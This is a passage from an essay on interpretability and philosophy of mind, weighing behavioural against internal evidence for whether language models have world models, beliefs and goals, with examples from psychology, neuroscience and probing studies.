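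Yet some of Konigsberg's best examples are behavioural. In one, researchers added an irrelevant sentence to school maths problems, such as a remark about books on a shelf in a question about the price of apples. Some models' scores fell by more than 20 percentage points. The researchers only changed the inputs and looked at the outputs, though Konigsberg describes such tests as going beyond the behavioural framework.

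Psychologists have also learned a great deal about internal processes from behaviour. In 1958 Jean Berko showed children a drawing of an invented creature called a "wug", then a drawing of two, which the children called "wugs". They had never heard the word, so they could not have memorised its plural and must have applied something like a rule. Konigsberg accepts that the psychologists who replaced the behaviourists kept using behaviour as evidence and denied only that it was sufficient. The complaint therefore applies mainly to counting correct answers. Konigsberg suggests a better test, which compares problems with a familiar structure and new content to problems with a new structure and familiar content. A system that reasons should do better on the first kind, and one that relies on memory should do better on the second.

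### The case for starting with behaviour

Some neuroscientists have made nearly the opposite complaint. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017) argued that their field had come to rely too heavily on new tools for recording and controlling brain cells. They doubted that scientists could work out what a brain does by examining its parts. Someone who studied an ostrich feather on its own, for example, would be unlikely to discover that flight exists. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *If Neuroscience Needs Behavior, What Does Behavioral Science Need?*, most psychologists probably found the argument obvious, while neuroscientists immediately began to debate it.

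*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) gives the example of weakly electric fish, which sense objects in the dark through distortions in an electric field they generate. When two of these fish meet, they adjust their fields to avoid jamming each other. Researchers had studied this response by applying electrical signals across the whole fish. Observations of the fish catching prey then showed that signals from other fish are broad but signals from prey are narrow. When the researchers applied narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

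Interventions can also mislead researchers who don't know what a part is for. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried neuroscientists' methods on a simulated computer chip that ran three old video games. They found transistors whose removal stopped *Donkey Kong* but not the other two games. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might have called these the *Donkey Kong* transistors, although each performs a simple operation that isn't specific to that game.

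Friedman and Duede apply the argument to language models. Suppose a probe finds an internal state that seems to mark a statement as true. The model might believe the statement, or it might only accept it for present purposes, as a defence lawyer may proceed as if a client were innocent. Philosophers say a belief should respond to evidence and stay much the same across situations, whereas acceptance depends on what is at stake. Friedman and Duede think current probes are too coarse to tell the two apart, so researchers need to observe the model in many situations, varying its instructions, its tools and the conversation so far.

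Geng and colleagues (2025) asked language models about questions such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, then had them choose between disposable and reusable cutlery. After the models had debated a question or read about it, both their stated opinions and their choices shifted. This finding is useful to anyone deciding how far to trust a model after a long conversation, whether or not the models have beliefs.

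To settle harder questions, Friedman and Duede recommend what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severe tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis being tested were false. In the example at the start of this section, the test that only 10% of systems without a model would pass is fairly severe, and the one that 60% would pass is not. Friedman and Duede accept that a result in one situation may not hold in another, so progress will be gradual.

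Their argument shows that researchers need to know what a system does before they can say what an internal state is for, so an investigation can begin with behaviour. It gives less reason to prefer behaviour to probes in general. The difference between belief and acceptance appears only when the situation changes, but researchers could change the situation and observe the internal state as well as the replies. If the state that marks a statement as true disappeared whenever the stakes rose, that would be evidence of acceptance.

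For the same reason, John Krakauer could co-write both the 2017 paper, which recommends studying behaviour to find out what the brain's parts are for, and the 2026 essay in The Transmitter, which warns against treating fluent behaviour as a sign of experience. A scientist can consistently begin with what a fish or a chatbot does and deny that this reveals what it experiences. There is more tension between the two pieces over mechanisms. The essay supports its conclusion partly by saying that AI systems learn statistical patterns, but by the paper's standard, a description of how a system learns or how its parts operate doesn't tell us what the whole system has come to do.

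### Does being predictable amount to having beliefs?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave behaviour a larger role. On his view, a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour reliably, across many situations, by treating it as a rational agent that has them. He called this approach the intentional stance. For example, someone playing against a chess program can assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, and so predict that it will protect its queen, without knowing how its code works. For Dennett, there is no further fact about whether the program really has these beliefs and desires, so enough behavioural evidence would settle the matter.

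This would not settle whether the system has an internal model. We could predict the behaviour of both the map-reader and the agent with the huge table of turns by assuming that they want to reach the exit and know where it is. On Dennett's view, both might count as believing that the exit is to the north, but only the map-reader uses a map. Dennett thought that once the intentional stance works for an object, investigators then try to interpret some of its internal states as representations.

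In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise a related problem about goals. They examine a measure from MacDermott and colleagues (2024), which scores how directed an agent is towards a goal by how well its decisions can be predicted by assuming it is pursuing that goal. A mouse that always heads for the cheese in a maze would score highly, unlike one that wandered at random. But the first mouse might be after this particular piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or anything yellow. In a maze that contains nothing but one piece of cheese, all these goals predict the same moves.

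Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system may not help, because different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's connections which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that goals can't be found inside a system. The classifier may have been the wrong tool, as Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge, and the first linear probes of the Othello network also did badly until other researchers changed what they probed for.

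They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a system fits the observer's framework rather than an objective property of the system. That is partly right, since the observer chooses which goals to consider, but the system's behaviour determines how well each goal fits. If someone puts cheese in one corner and a yellow sponge in another, a mouse that wants cheese will behave differently from a mouse that wants anything yellow. Some descriptions will always fit the behaviour equally well, but experiments can rule out many others. World models raise the same issue. An observer can describe a map in more or less detail, but an agent that uses the map should still change its route when someone edits the map to close a corridor.

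### What would change a sceptic's mind?

Gilestro complains that some sceptics concede everything an AI system does and then call it imitation, without saying what would persuade them otherwise. Gilestro's example is the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who holds that intelligence requires engaging with meanings and that language models process only the formal structure of text. On this view, the models lack intelligence however well they perform. Gilestro objects that Floridi never says what observation would show that a model was processing meanings.

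Gilestro therefore asks sceptics to name in advance a measurable result that would change their minds, and that would also count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal. If "real understanding" would make no result more or less likely, whether in behaviour or inside the system, no result can change the probability that a system has it. A sceptic who starts with a probability of zero will also stay at zero whatever the results.

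The complaint doesn't apply to every sceptic. Gilestro accepts that someone can reasonably doubt, for example, whether a language model's words are connected to the world, as long as they say what evidence would bear on the question.

Enthusiasts should meet the same demand. If they count every success as evidence of a world model and explain every failure as poor use of that model, their view is also immune to evidence. Rushing points out that nobody can consistently expect a test to support the same conclusion whatever the result. In the first example, the observer should expect a pass 66% of the time, which would raise the probability to 27%, and a failure 34% of the time, which would lower it to 6%. Weighted by how likely each result is, these average 20%, the observer's starting probability.

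Disputes about internal models are easier to settle than disputes about "real" understanding, because if a system uses an internal model, changing that model should change the system's behaviour. When Beckmann and colleagues edited the taxi's position inside the street-map network, the network's next move usually changed to match the new position. Anyone who still denies that the network uses an internal record of where the taxi is should be able to say what other result would convince them.
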